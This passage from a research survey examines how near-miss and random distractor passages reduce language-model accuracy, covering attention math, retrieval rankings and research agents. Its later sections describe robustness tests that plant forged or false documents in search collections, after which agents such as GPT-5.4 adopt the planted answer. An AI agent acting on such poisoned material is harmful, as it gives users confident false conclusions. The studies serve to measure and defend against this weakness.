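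Individual results sometimes go the other way. On MultihopRAG, another test that draws on several documents, DeepSeek-R1 scored 41.0 with random documents and 63.3 with near-misses. No other model lost more than 10 points to random documents on that test, so this may be a quirk of one run. With near-misses, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b each lost less than 7 points, while the other five models lost more than half their scores. The researchers ran only DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b through an outside hosting service, and a difference in set-up could partly explain their smaller losses.

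The self-awareness test, a set of multiple-choice questions about how a model regards itself, is a more informative exception. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.9 without distractors, 92.1 with near-misses, 85.4 with random documents and 76.3 with random chat. These questions have no gold passage for a near-miss to compete with. A long conversation between strangers might change how the model presents itself, though the researchers did not test this.

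On BBQ, a test of social bias, near-misses lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 93.0 to 33.7, while random documents lowered it only to 87.0. The paper's discussion attributes the larger drop to random content, but its table lists the 33.7 under near-misses.

### Whole documents of matched length

Luo and colleagues designed their benchmark, MUDDLE, to separate the effect of topic from the effect of length. It has 270 questions about 85 long documents, including academic papers, product manuals and financial reports. For each question, they added two or four other documents, either on the same topic as the source or chosen at random.

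The random documents were the near-misses for other questions, so the same financial report could be a near-miss for one question and noise for another. Both kinds of distractor came from the same pool and were 10 to 40 pages long. With two documents added, the median context was 84 pages in the near-miss condition and 86 in the random condition.

| Model | Source only | 2 near-misses | 2 random | 4 near-misses | 4 random |
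|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

*Percentage of questions answered correctly.*

For gpt-5-mini, the gap between near-misses and random documents is 8 questions out of 270 with two documents and 11 with four. The gap is statistically significant when the two conditions are pooled (p = 0.016). The other two models each show the expected order with one document count and the reverse with the other, but these differences of two to seven questions could easily be chance. Each figure comes from a single run.

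The near-miss contexts were also longer than the random ones, by 11% in characters with two documents and 6% with four, so a little of gpt-5-mini's gap may be due to the extra text.

These effects are tiny compared with NoisyBench's, perhaps partly because of how the documents were selected. Luo and colleagues rejected any candidate that seemed to give away the correct answer, but they did not look for documents that suggested a wrong one. A 25-page manual for a similar product may contain nothing that a model could mistake for the answer, and the previous section's evidence suggests that a similar topic alone does little harm. The smaller effects could also be due to the newer models, and the study does not separate these two explanations.

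### Harm that needs no resemblance

Long stretches of unrelated text can seriously hurt a model's performance even when nothing in them competes with the evidence. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the facts needed for a problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and filler in between. They used essays as filler, then blank spaces, and finally tokens hidden from the model. With the hidden tokens, the model could attend to exactly the same words as in a prompt without filler, and only the distance between the facts and the question changed.

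Accuracy still fell with 30,000 hidden tokens. Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 97% to 47% on adding three numbers from a list, and from 62.8% to 41.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Mistral 7B dropped from 66% to 32% on the addition task and from 53.8% to 42.0% on MMLU.

The models could still retrieve the facts. With essays as filler, Llama copied the problem word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases at the same length, yet its accuracy was 24.2% lower than with the short prompt. Du and colleagues connect this drop to training, which biases models towards the distances between facts and questions that they have seen most often.

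Blank spaces hurt the performance of larger commercial models much less. OpenAI's GPT-4o lost 7 points on grade-school mathematics at 30,000 tokens, 1 point on MMLU and nothing on the addition task, while Google's Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the mathematics. The results for Anthropic's Claude contain identical rows for two tasks, which suggests a copying error, so they are best set aside.

This damage comes from length, so near-misses of the same length should cause it too. It therefore roughly cancels out when researchers compare near-misses with equally long noise, but not when a developer has to choose between a few near-misses and a great deal of noise. In tests by Amiraz and colleagues, one hard distractor lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 6.7 points, while 30,000 tokens that the model could not attend to lowered its MMLU score by 21 points. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough,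 but enough noise clearly does more harm than one near-miss.

Unrelated text also hurts performance on competition mathematics, where the problem statement already contains everything the model needs. *Lost in the Noise* includes AIME25, a set of problems from a 2025 American contest. Adding random documents lowered the scores of all seven models, by 6 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b and by as much as 23 points for Qwen3-4B.

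Three of the models did worse with random documents than with near-misses. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, fell from 73.3 to 63.2 with random documents but only to 70.0 with near-misses. The distractors for this dataset were noticeably shorter than those for the others, presumably because Gemini wrote shorter near-misses for it, which may be why the near-misses did less harm. DeepSeek-R1 was a large exception, scoring 69.8 with random documents and 41.4 with near-misses, so near-misses can do more harm than random documents even in mathematics.

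### When near-misses do more harm

Across NoisyBench's 77 combinations of a model and a dataset, the kind of task made a large difference to whether near-misses lowered the score more than random documents did.

| Task | Near-misses worse | Equal | Random documents worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions over documents | 19 | 0 | 2 |
| Tool use | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Reasoning problems | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Values and biases | 9 | 2 | 10 |

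The ordering almost always holds for questions over documents, where the model has to pick one piece of text over another. It does not hold overall for tests of values and biases, where BBQ mostly follows it and the survival-instinct test mostly reverses it. Some of these differences are a fraction of a point, so the exact counts matter less than the contrast between the first row and the last.

Even for questions over documents, near-misses do more harm than random text only if the amounts of text are similar and, probably, only if the near-misses offer a wrong answer. Many search results do, but many of MUDDLE's documents may not. The difference does not depend on random text being harmless or helpful. Llama 2 did worse with related passages than with random ones when the gold passage came last, where random passages lowered its score only a little. It also did worse with related passages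 when the gold passage came first, where random passages lowered its score by more than 20 points.

It is less clear how far the ordering extends to newer models. In the matched test with the most recent models, only gpt-5-mini showed a reliable gap, and none of these comparisons includes the strongest systems of late 2026.

Near-misses still mislead models. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of questions correctly from gold passages alone, 64.6% with outdated passages, 55.6% with a mixture of naturally occurring distractors, and 34.0% with the most damaging of the deliberately misleading distractors. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 70.1%, 63.9%, 61.8% and 34.7% in the same conditions. The paper reports no condition with unrelated text, so these results show that plausible distractors still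 greatly reduce accuracy, but not how much the same amount of noise would have reduced it.

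## How near-misses compete for a model's attention

The experiments so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Attention, the calculation that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next one, offers a partial explanation of why near-misses and noise have different effects. The tokens share a fixed total of weight, and a token that scores almost as high as the evidence gets much more of it than a low-scoring token does.

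### From scores to weights

A language model contains many attention heads, small units that each run the same calculation with different settings. When the model is about to produce a token, a head computes a list of numbers for the current position (the query) and another for each earlier token (its key). The head scores each earlier token by multiplying the matching entries of the query and key, adding up the products and dividing by a constant. A high score means the key fits the query well.

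A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

weight of a token = e^(its score) / (sum of e^score over all tokens)

The weights add up to one, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it. The head then uses these weights to average a third list, the tokens' values, and passes the average to the rest of the model.

The exponential turns small differences in score into large differences in weight. A one-point lead multiplies a token's weight by 2.7, a three-point lead by 20 and a six-point lead by about 400. For simplicity, suppose three of the passages about Lincoln were single tokens with the invented scores below.

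| Passage | Score | e^score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham Lincoln's date of birth | 9 | 8,103 | 73.1% |
| Robert Lincoln's date of birth | 8 | 2,981 | 26.9% |
| Sourdough | 1 | 2.7 | 0.02% |

About 1,100 sourdough passages would together take as much weight as the one about Robert.

### The gold passage's share

Gao and colleagues worked out what happens when near-misses gradually replace easier distractors in a context of constant length. Suppose the gold passage has G tokens, each with score z, and the distractors have T tokens. A share p of the distractor tokens belongs to near-misses, which score below the gold passage by a logit margin Δh, and the rest score below it by a larger margin, Δe.

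The exponentials then add up to G·e^z for the gold passage, pT·e^(z−Δh) for the near-misses and (1 − p)T·e^(z−Δe) for the easier distractors. Dividing everything by G·e^z gives

gold passage's weight = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c),

where a = (T/G)·e^(−Δe), b = (T/G)·e^(−Δh), and c is the corresponding term for the question and instructions. So a is the distractors' combined weight relative to the gold passage's if all of them are easy, and b is the same quantity if all of them are near-misses. The paper's own version leaves out G, as if the gold passage were one token long. This changes the size of a, b and c but not the ratios between them.

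The denominator, D, increases with p at a rate of b − a, so the weight falls whenever b is larger than a. The slope is −(b − a)/D², which gets flatter as D grows, so the weight falls fastest at the start. The second derivative, 2(b − a)²/D³, is always positive, so the curve is convex.

With a = 1, b = 340 and c = 0, the numbers are:

| Share of near-misses (p) | Gold passage's weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
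| 0.01 | 18.6% |
| 0.1 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.3% |

About 95% of the total fall happens in the first tenth of the range. Convexity alone does not guarantee such a steep start. With b = 2 instead of 340, only 14% of the fall would happen in the first tenth, compared with 10% for a straight line.

The ratio of 340 comes from measurements on Llama-3.1-8B. Gao and colleagues used 50 questions to find its retrieval heads, the 1–2% of heads most responsible for locating relevant text, and measured margins on another 150 questions. The margin was about 7–10 for easy distractors and 2–3 for near-misses. The mean gap between the two was 5.83, and e^5.83 is about 340. At that ratio, near-misses that make up a tenth of the distractors receive about 97% of the attention weight given to distractors.

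These easy distractors were repetitions of a filler text that begins "The grass is green", and the paper reports no margins for ordinary unrelated passages. Those passages probably score higher than the filler, so 340 likely overstates a near-miss's advantage over realistic noise. The gap in margins also shrank from 8.0 when 1% of the distractors were near-misses to 4.1 at 90%, so the ratio fell from about 2,980 to 60. The researchers argue that this makes the early drop even steeper. They may be right, but the proof of convexity treats the margins as fixed.

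### Accuracy as near-misses replace filler

To test whether accuracy follows the same curve, Gao and colleagues built contexts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens from passages of 100 to 150 tokens each. They shuffled the gold passage among the distractors and ran 200 questions per setting. The results below are for Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, with the repeated filler as the easy distractor.

| Model | 0% | 1% | 10% | 100% | Part of the loss in the first 10% |
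|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5 | 35.0 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 85.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 69.0 | 45.5 | 32.5 | 63% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 50% |

*Percentage of questions answered correctly, by the share of distractors that were near-misses.*

If every near-miss did equal damage, each percentage in the last column would be 10%. All four are far above that, though they are rough because each score is based on 200 questions and has a standard error of about 2 to 3.5 points. The paper's text attributes the 58% to Qwen2.5-7B, but its detailed results give that figure for Llama-3.1-8B.

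At this length, the first 10% of near-miss text is roughly 100 passages. At 4,000 tokens it is only about three, and the early drop disappeared for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 89.0 without near-misses, 89.5 with 10% near-misses and 82.5 with only near-misses.

The formula predicts that a handful of near-misses in a short prompt will draw much less attention away from the gold passage than a hundred in a long one. With a 128-token gold passage and margins of 8.5 and 2.5, and ignoring c, the gold passage's weight at 128,000 tokens is 83% when none of the distractors are near-misses, 11% when a tenth are, and about 1% when all are. At 4,000 tokens, the corresponding weights are 99%, 79% and 28%.

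Gao and colleagues also repeated the tests with random Wikipedia passages instead of the filler, which lets readers compare near-misses with realistic noise at equal length.

| Question set and model | Repeated filler | Random passages | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 82.5 | 62.0 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5 | 91.5 | 77.5 |
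| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0 | 49.0 | 48.0 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-Next-80B | 90.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 |

*Percentage of questions answered correctly at 128,000 tokens, with all distractors of one kind.*

On Natural Questions, near-misses did clearly more harm than random passages. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one place, random passages did nearly as much harm as near-misses. The paper does not explain this difference. Repeated filler may make the evidence easy to spot, and any varied text would then remove that advantage.

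### Why accuracy does not follow attention exactly

When near-misses fill the context, the formula gives the gold passage about 1% of the weight, yet Llama-3.1-8B still answered 62% of the questions correctly. It could answer some of them from memory. Many passages found by keyword search also contain no rival answer, so they take weight from the gold passage without supporting another answer.

Models also seem to need only a certain amount of attention on the evidence to answer correctly. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, asked five small models for a code stated once in the context, as in "The secret code of the river is 4821", and recorded how much attention eight heads gave that statement. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, performance hardly changed as attention fell from well over half to about 0.35, then worsened steeply. If other models behave like this, an initial fall in attention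 will barely affect accuracy, so accuracy will not decline in proportion to attention.

Across 126,473 trials, the attention weight on the evidence explained 35–58% of the variation in how much probability the correct answer lost, while context length explained 2–8%. These figures support the competition account less strongly than they appear to, because most of the loss came from contexts where another statement gave the river a different code, and no reader could tell which code was right. In contexts without such a contradiction, losses were small and attention explained only 2–10% of their variation. Liu also measured attention and performance in the same runs without changing either, and describes the findings as predictive, not causal.

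Unrelated text barely lowered accuracy in these tests, as softmax would suggest for tokens with low scores. Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed between 96% and 100% correct with up to 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence. When Liu hid the same text from the model but kept its place in the sequence, accuracy dropped to about half. The harm may therefore come from an unfamiliar gap in the positions rather than from length itself, which casts some doubt on the experiment by Du and colleagues in which hidden tokens lowered accuracy. The doubt is weaker for reasoning tasks. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, Liu compared visible and hidden text only up to about 4,000 tokens, where the model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with visible filler and 53.9% with hidden filler.

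A model can also attend to the right item and still give the wrong answer. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave 15 models a test borrowed from psychology. The model reads a series of letters and reports whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. The near-misses, called lures, are letters that match at a neighbouring position instead. For N = 2, the median model wrongly reported a match for 79% of lures but only 4% of other non-matching letters.

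When the models missed a true match, their most important heads had usually attended to the correct letter, and had attended elsewhere in only 7–16% of cases for N between 2 and 4. When the models mistook a lure for a match, the heads had mostly attended to the lure. Even then, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers could identify 95% of those lures for N = 2. The information needed to reject the lure was present but had little effect on the output.

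### The best-scoring distractor

The formula gives all near-misses the same margin. Real scores vary, and a long context gives more chances for some distractor to score unusually high. Ghaffari and colleagues turned this into an upper limit on accuracy, using these assumptions:

- There are N distractors, with independent scores drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
- One item is decisive, and its score never exceeds γ.
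- If that item gets less than a share ρ of the weight, the model's accuracy is at most a₀, for instance the rate it would achieve by guessing.

Let τ be the softmax temperature, a number that divides every score and is normally 1. A single distractor with a score of γ + τ·log((1 − ρ)/ρ) is enough to push the decisive item down to the share ρ. The probability that all N distractors stay below this level is the probability for one of them raised to the power N, so

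accuracy ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀)·Φ([γ + τ·log((1 − ρ)/ρ)]/σ)^N.

For a simple case, set a₀ = 0, ρ = ½ and σ = τ = 1. The limit becomes Φ(γ)^N.

| Distractors (N) | Limit on accuracy when γ = 3 | γ needed for a 90% limit | γ needed to keep half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 26% | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| 10,000 | Almost 0 | 4.3 | 9.7 |

The third column grows roughly like √(2 log N), which is the paper's main result. A fixed margin eventually fails, though the required margin grows slowly.

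The last column, which is not from the paper, applies the same assumptions but counts the combined weight of all the distractors. This requires γ to be about log N + ½. With 100 distractors and γ = 3, the bound allows 87% accuracy, but the decisive item would typically hold only about 11% of the weight, and accuracy under these assumptions would be close to a₀. So √(2 log N) is a minimum, and a model whose margin grew at just that rate would still fail.

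Ghaffari and colleagues tested the assumptions on Google's Gemma-3-4B with 20, 50 and 100 unrelated sentences, using the logarithm of each sentence's attention weight. The values did not follow a bell curve at any size, and at 100 sentences they were not independent. The highest standardised values averaged 2.31, 4.18 and 3.02, compared with predictions of 2.45, 2.80 and 3.04 from √(2 log N). The researchers consider these predictions the right order of magnitude.

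The match is weaker than it looks, because √(2 log N) overstates the maximum for small N. For a bell curve, the exact average maximums are 1.87, 2.25 and 2.51, so the best-scoring sentences stood out more than the theory assumes. The model still answered correctly in all 30 trials.

Two behavioural tests are consistent with the theory, but neither is a strong test of it. In one, the secret-code experiment with Gemma, accuracy fell to 33% with two look-alike decoys, then levelled off at 7–13% between 5 and 35 decoys. Softmax predicts a steep drop followed by a plateau, because k rivals that score the same as the evidence leave it with a weight of 1/(k + 1). But a blind guess would succeed at the same rate, so the experiment cannot distinguish captured attention from an unanswerable question.

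In the other test, Ghaffari and colleagues hid a fact and several decoys with different values among sentences from a novel and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the fact. It was right in all 10 trials with 100 sentences, and in 8 of 10 trials at each of 300, 500 and 1,000 sentences. Every wrong answer was one of the decoy values, so the decoys misled the model. The decline in accuracy could easily be chance, since comparing two errors in ten trials with none in ten gives a p-value of about 0.47. The fitted curve also levels off at 78%. Under the theory, that would be the model's accuracy when it barely attends to the evidence, which is implausibly high when several decoys offer competing values.

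### Changing the weights

Gao and colleagues controlled the share of near-misses, so they could show that adding near-misses lowered accuracy. But they measured the margins without changing them, so they couldn't establish that lost attention caused the drop. Experiments that change a model's attention come closer to testing that mechanism.

The simplest change is to lower the temperature τ, which widens every margin. At τ = 0.9, a margin of 2.5 becomes about 2.8, and near-misses lose about a quarter of their weight relative to the gold passage. Gao and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, but accuracy fell at every share of near-misses. They suggest that the rest of the model had adapted during training to the weights that τ = 1 produces. Lowering τ also favours the highest-scoring token even when it belongs to a distractor, and it affects heads unrelated to retrieval.

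Other tests of sharpening had mixed results. Gong sharpened attention in only the three most important heads and found a median gain in d′ of at most 0.05. When Gong changed all heads at once, flatter attention worked best in 19 of 30 cases and sharper attention in only two.

Sharpening attention works better when the model trains with it. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a small model had to name the one relevant document in its context. As the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, the relevant document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, and accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0.2%. A version trained with attention scores multiplied by a factor that grows with log N reached about 17% accuracy on the largest collection. The relevant document still received only about 2% of that layer's attention, but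 this was ten times as much as without the scaling.

Raising the weight of selected tokens gives better evidence that attention matters. In *DySCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used retrieval heads to pick out the most relevant tokens at each step, then added a constant to those tokens' scores in every head. In one test, the model had to follow a path through a long list of links that all had the same form. At 16,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B improved from 19% to 33%. It reached only 20% when random heads chose the tokens, so the gain depended on which tokens received the extra weight.

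This is fairly direct evidence that too little attention to the right text causes some errors. It is weaker evidence about near-misses, because any near-miss that also attracts the retrieval heads gets the same boost. The method therefore mainly helps the right text compete with the many weaker distractors.

The opposite approach is to stop heads from reading the distractors. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) identified about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, that attended to irrelevant text while contributing less to the correct answer. Blocking these heads' access to the added context at the point of answering recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks. The heads gave the right answer less support mainly because they drew less from the question, as one would expect if attention weights have a fixed total. The distracting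 text did not directly lower their support for the answer.

But when Kukreja and colleagues blocked a broader set of middle-layer heads from reading the distractor directly, the correct answer regained almost none of its lost support. Replacing those heads' outputs with outputs from a run without the distractor restored 41–90% of it, so much of the harm must have reached the heads indirectly. The researchers also chose their ten heads using unrelated text, so the result explains harm from noise at least as well as harm from near-misses.

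Gong's experiment bears more directly on near-misses, because its lures closely resemble the right item. Gong left the attention scores unchanged and partly erased the identity of every letter except the one the model should have compared. This raised d′ in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N, by a median of 0.60, about twelve times the best median gain from sharpening. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, did better at N = 3 with the other letters partly erased than it normally did at N = 2. The method is not a practical fix, because it requires knowing the right item in advance. But the result indicates that much of the harm in this task came from the content of the wrong items, and that sharper attention in the main heads barely reduced this harm.

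## How search and agents bring near-misses into the context

The total harm from near-misses depends on how many reach the model and how much damage each one does. Search selects passages that appear to fit the query, so it often returns near-misses but almost never returns unrelated passages.

Suppose a collection holds 20 near-misses for some question and a million unrelated passages. The search lets each near-miss through with probability 0.3 and each unrelated passage with probability one in a million. On average, the context receives

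20 × 0.3 = 6 near-misses and 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1 unrelated passage.

Near-misses make up 0.002% of this collection but about 86% of the distractors in the model's context. If total harm is the number of passages that reach the context times the harm of each, near-misses do six times as much harm as noise even if each is no more harmful than an unrelated passage. If each is five times as harmful, they do 30 times as much.

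These numbers are invented, and the multiplication probably overstates the difference between one near-miss and six, since Gao and colleagues found that the first near-misses in a long context caused most of the harm. The example also assumes that the search has a pass mark, but most searches return a fixed number of passages, say ten. If the collection has only one gold passage, the other nine are the next-best matches, and a better search returns closer near-misses.

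### Rank and search quality

Amiraz and colleagues averaged the distracting effect (the probability that a model answers from an irrelevant passage instead of abstaining) at each position in the search results. The average decreased down the ranking for every search method they tried, so the most misleading irrelevant passages tended to be at the top. Adding a reranker raised the average in roughly the first five positions.

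This average covers only the irrelevant passages. A good reranker also leaves fewer of those near the top, so the result does not show whether the whole context becomes more distracting. In *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) averaged over everything the search returned, giving relevant passages a distraction score of zero. By that measure too, their embedding search returned more distracting results than their keyword search, although more of its results were relevant.

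The search covered 27 million Wikipedia passages, using questions from three standard sets. A reranker then reordered the first 25 results. As before, "hard" means a distracting effect above 0.8.

| Search | Hard distractor in top 5 | Hard distractor in top 10 | Correct with top 5 | Correct with top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 37.1 | 50.5 | 51.2 | 54.7 |
| Keyword and reranker | 49.3 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 59.9 |
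| Embedding | 49.8 | 62.8 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| Embedding and reranker | 52.7 | 65.5 | 68.5 | 70.2 |

*Percentage of questions. The last two columns are for Qwen-2.5-7B with the passages in ranked order.*

With either embedding search, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten. The paper concludes that these passages lower accuracy on over 60% of questions, but the measurement doesn't establish this. A passage is classed as hard based on how the model responds to it alone, and many of these contexts also contained a relevant passage that the model could use.

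One of the paper's example questions is when the United States last hosted the Olympics. The answer is 2002, when Salt Lake City hosted the Winter Games. A passage about the Summer Games, with a distracting effect of 0.98, gives 1996 as the most recent American host year. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 1996 when this passage came last of five, next to the question, and 2002 when it came third.

Cuconasu and colleagues tried several arrangements that put the best-ranked passages where the model uses them most, and none did reliably better than a random order. They suggest that the top ranks hold both the relevant passages and the worst distractors, so favouring those ranks makes the model rely more on both.

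Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, tested whether wrong results from a stronger search do more harm. They gave models one gold passage and a growing number of wrong passages, which came from the embedding model e5 (the strongest of the three searches), a weaker embedding model, a keyword search or a random draw. Accuracy generally fell as they added passages, and it fell most with those from e5. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed largely accurate with random passages but not with those from the searches. The gold passage was always present, so the difference must come from the wrong passages.

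In ordinary use, adding results also raises the chance of including the gold passage. Jin and colleagues found that as they added e5 results, the accuracy of all four models first rose and then either fell sharply or levelled off. With keyword search, it mostly kept rising or fell only slightly. The longer context could explain a decline, but not why the decline was steeper with e5 at similar numbers of passages.

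A reranker can rank forged passages above the real evidence, because a passage with a false date can fit the question just as well as one with the true date. Won and colleagues mixed forged passages that supported a plausible wrong answer into search results and had a reranker sort them. On a set of medical exam questions with 24 passages each, the forged passages had an average rank of 2.2 and the gold passages 3.7. On astronomy questions, also with 24 passages each, the averages were 3.6 and 6.4.

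### The gain from finding more gold passages

Hard distractors are not a reason for developers to prefer a worse search, because the searches in the table above that returned the most of them also produced the most correct answers. Switching from keyword to embedding search put a hard distractor in the top five for another 12.7% of questions, but accuracy still rose by 16.8 points. In the earlier tests by Amiraz and colleagues, a hard distractor next to the gold passage lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy by 8.7 points, so the extra distractors would lower overall accuracy by about 0.127 × 8.7, or 1.1 points. The estimate is rough, and the loss is probably larger on questions where the search finds no relevant passage, but it would have to be many times larger to cancel the gain.

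The two middle rows of the table support the same conclusion. Keyword search with a reranker and embedding search without one had hard distractors in the top five about equally often (49.3% and 49.8%), but their accuracy differed by almost 9 points.

The gain also appears in collections that researchers deliberately filled with near-misses. To build *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) split 830 difficult questions into simpler ones, ran web searches on the parts and kept the results as distractors. Each question has about 76 distractors and 6 documents that contain real evidence, in a collection of about 100,000. OpenAI's GPT-5, which could search repeatedly, answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with keyword search. With a strong embedding model, it answered 70.1% correctly and needed slightly fewer searches.

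Part of that gap may reflect a badly tuned keyword search. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) used the same collection with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and found that the default keyword settings handled long documents poorly. Better settings raised the model's accuracy from 25.9% to 50.6%, above the 42.1% it reached with the embedding model, but the team chose those settings using the test questions.

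Their results for reranking are more consistent. They tried three rerankers at three depths with three searches, and accuracy rose in all 27 combinations. The best combination raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 57.2% to 68.9% and cut the average number of searches from 31.0 to 27.6. So the irrelevant passages that remain after reranking may well be more misleading, as Amiraz and colleagues found, but in these tests the extra relevant passages more than made up for it.

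The gain from search depends on finding useful evidence. *NoteVQA* (2026) tested a large Qwen model on 252 questions from online communities, with and without web search. Searching corrected 33 wrong answers but made 28 right answers wrong, for a net gain of five. Only 0.12% of the model's web searches and 5.7% of its page visits turned up useful evidence. The study does not establish that near-misses caused the 28 losses, and some answers would probably have changed between two runs anyway. Still, when a model finds almost no gold passages, search brings little benefit to offset the harm from the other passages it finds.

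### What happens over several searches

An agent is a model that chooses its own actions in a loop. A research agent writes a query, reads the results, and uses them to decide whether to search again or answer. Searching repeatedly gives it more chances to find the gold passage, but also lets a near-miss influence later searches.

Suppose an agent looking for Abraham Lincoln's date of birth finds the passage about Robert and searches for "Lincoln born 1 August 1843" to confirm it. The new query resembles passages about Robert more than the original question did. In the invented example, the probability of each near-miss entering the context might rise from 0.3 to 0.6, so 12 of them would enter, and the gold passage would be less likely to appear. Several sources would then agree on the date only because they are all about Robert.

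*Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) examined 175 runs in which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini searched in rounds. In one recurring problem, early searches found a cluster of passages on a neighbouring topic, and later searches kept returning them even after the model had substantially reworded its query. In other runs, the model wrote a new query each time but kept pursuing the same part of the question.

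*Lost in the Noise* compared reasoning models with agents built from them that could use tools such as a search and a calculator. The agents did better than the plain models on clean inputs but worse on inputs with distractors. The paper suggests that agents rely too readily on tool outputs, carry mistaken guesses from one step to the next, and make further tool calls based on contaminated context. These explanations are plausible, but the comparison does not test them separately. The agents also did worse than the plain models when the distractors were random documents or random chats, so they seem to be vulnerable to distractors in general, not just near-misses.

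### Newer agents and a single false document

Newer agents show much larger losses when a document directly states a wrong answer. *DRNOISE* (2026) gave agents 100 research tasks whose answers they had to piece together from records. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on a given date and delivered all its March shipments on time. Two sets of records, such as certificate lists and delivery logs, lead to the same supplier, but no single document gives the answer. The researchers then added one short trade review that names a different supplier.

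| Model | Original collection | With one false document | Correct answers that switched to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |

*The first two columns give the percentage of tasks answered correctly. The last gives the percentage of tasks solved in the original collection that the agent answered with the planted value after the change.*

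The study did not add an unrelated document for comparison, but the collection already contained the roughly 100,000 documents of BrowseComp-Plus, nearly all of them irrelevant to any given task. The agents did well despite these. In the traced runs, GPT-5.4's searches returned the one false document, a near-miss, on all 100 tasks, which is an extreme case of the selection effect.

GPT-5.4 also searched less when the false document was present, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. It found at least one truthful record on every task, but it found a complete set on only 16% of tasks, down from 45%. When the researchers put all the task's records directly into the prompt, GPT-5.4 solved every task without the false document and 91 of 100 with it. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from ending the search too early rather than from an inability to weigh the evidence. However, putting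 the records in the prompt also removed all the unrelated documents. In addition, in two runs that the researchers examined closely, GPT-5.4 gave the false answer even after retrieving records that disproved it.

The paper includes a simple model of early stopping. Suppose an agent needs m more searches to disprove a false claim and has a probability s of stopping before each one. If it accepts the claim whenever it stops early and rejects it otherwise, then

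probability of the false answer = 1 − (1 − s)^m.

At s = 0.2, this is 20% if the agent needs one more search, 49% if it needs three and 67% if it needs five. Raising the search limit would not help, because the agent stops before reaching it. The study did not estimate s or m for any real agent.

The effect depends heavily on how directly each document states its answer. Replacing one set of records with a true report that stated the correct answer outright raised GPT-5.4's score with the false document from 12 to 63 out of 100. The main reported losses therefore probably apply to questions where the model has to work out the correct answer while a document states the wrong one directly.

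*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found a smaller but still large effect in written research reports. It tested Google's Gemini Deep Research and two open agent systems, each with three underlying models. One misleading document raised the average share of reports that endorsed its false conclusion from zero to 54.7%. Adding more misleading documents or giving them a higher search rank made little difference, which is another reason not to estimate the total harm by multiplying the harm of one near-miss by the number that get through.

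Distractors can also lengthen a search. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) added distractor records to tasks for agents built on DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models. The agents made an average of 0.3 to 1.7 more information requests when the necessary evidence was available, and about one more when it was missing. Perhaps a distractor that offers no answer gives the agent more to check, while one that states an answer gives it a reason to stop. Neither study directly varied whether the distractors stated an answer.

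### Longer reasoning

Models can also put in more effort by reasoning longer before they answer. In *Lost in the Noise*, reasoning grew longer and accuracy fell as distractors became more similar to the question. Longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs, so the extra reasoning was not simply a response to more text. When the context contained near-misses, longer reasoning also went with lower accuracy.

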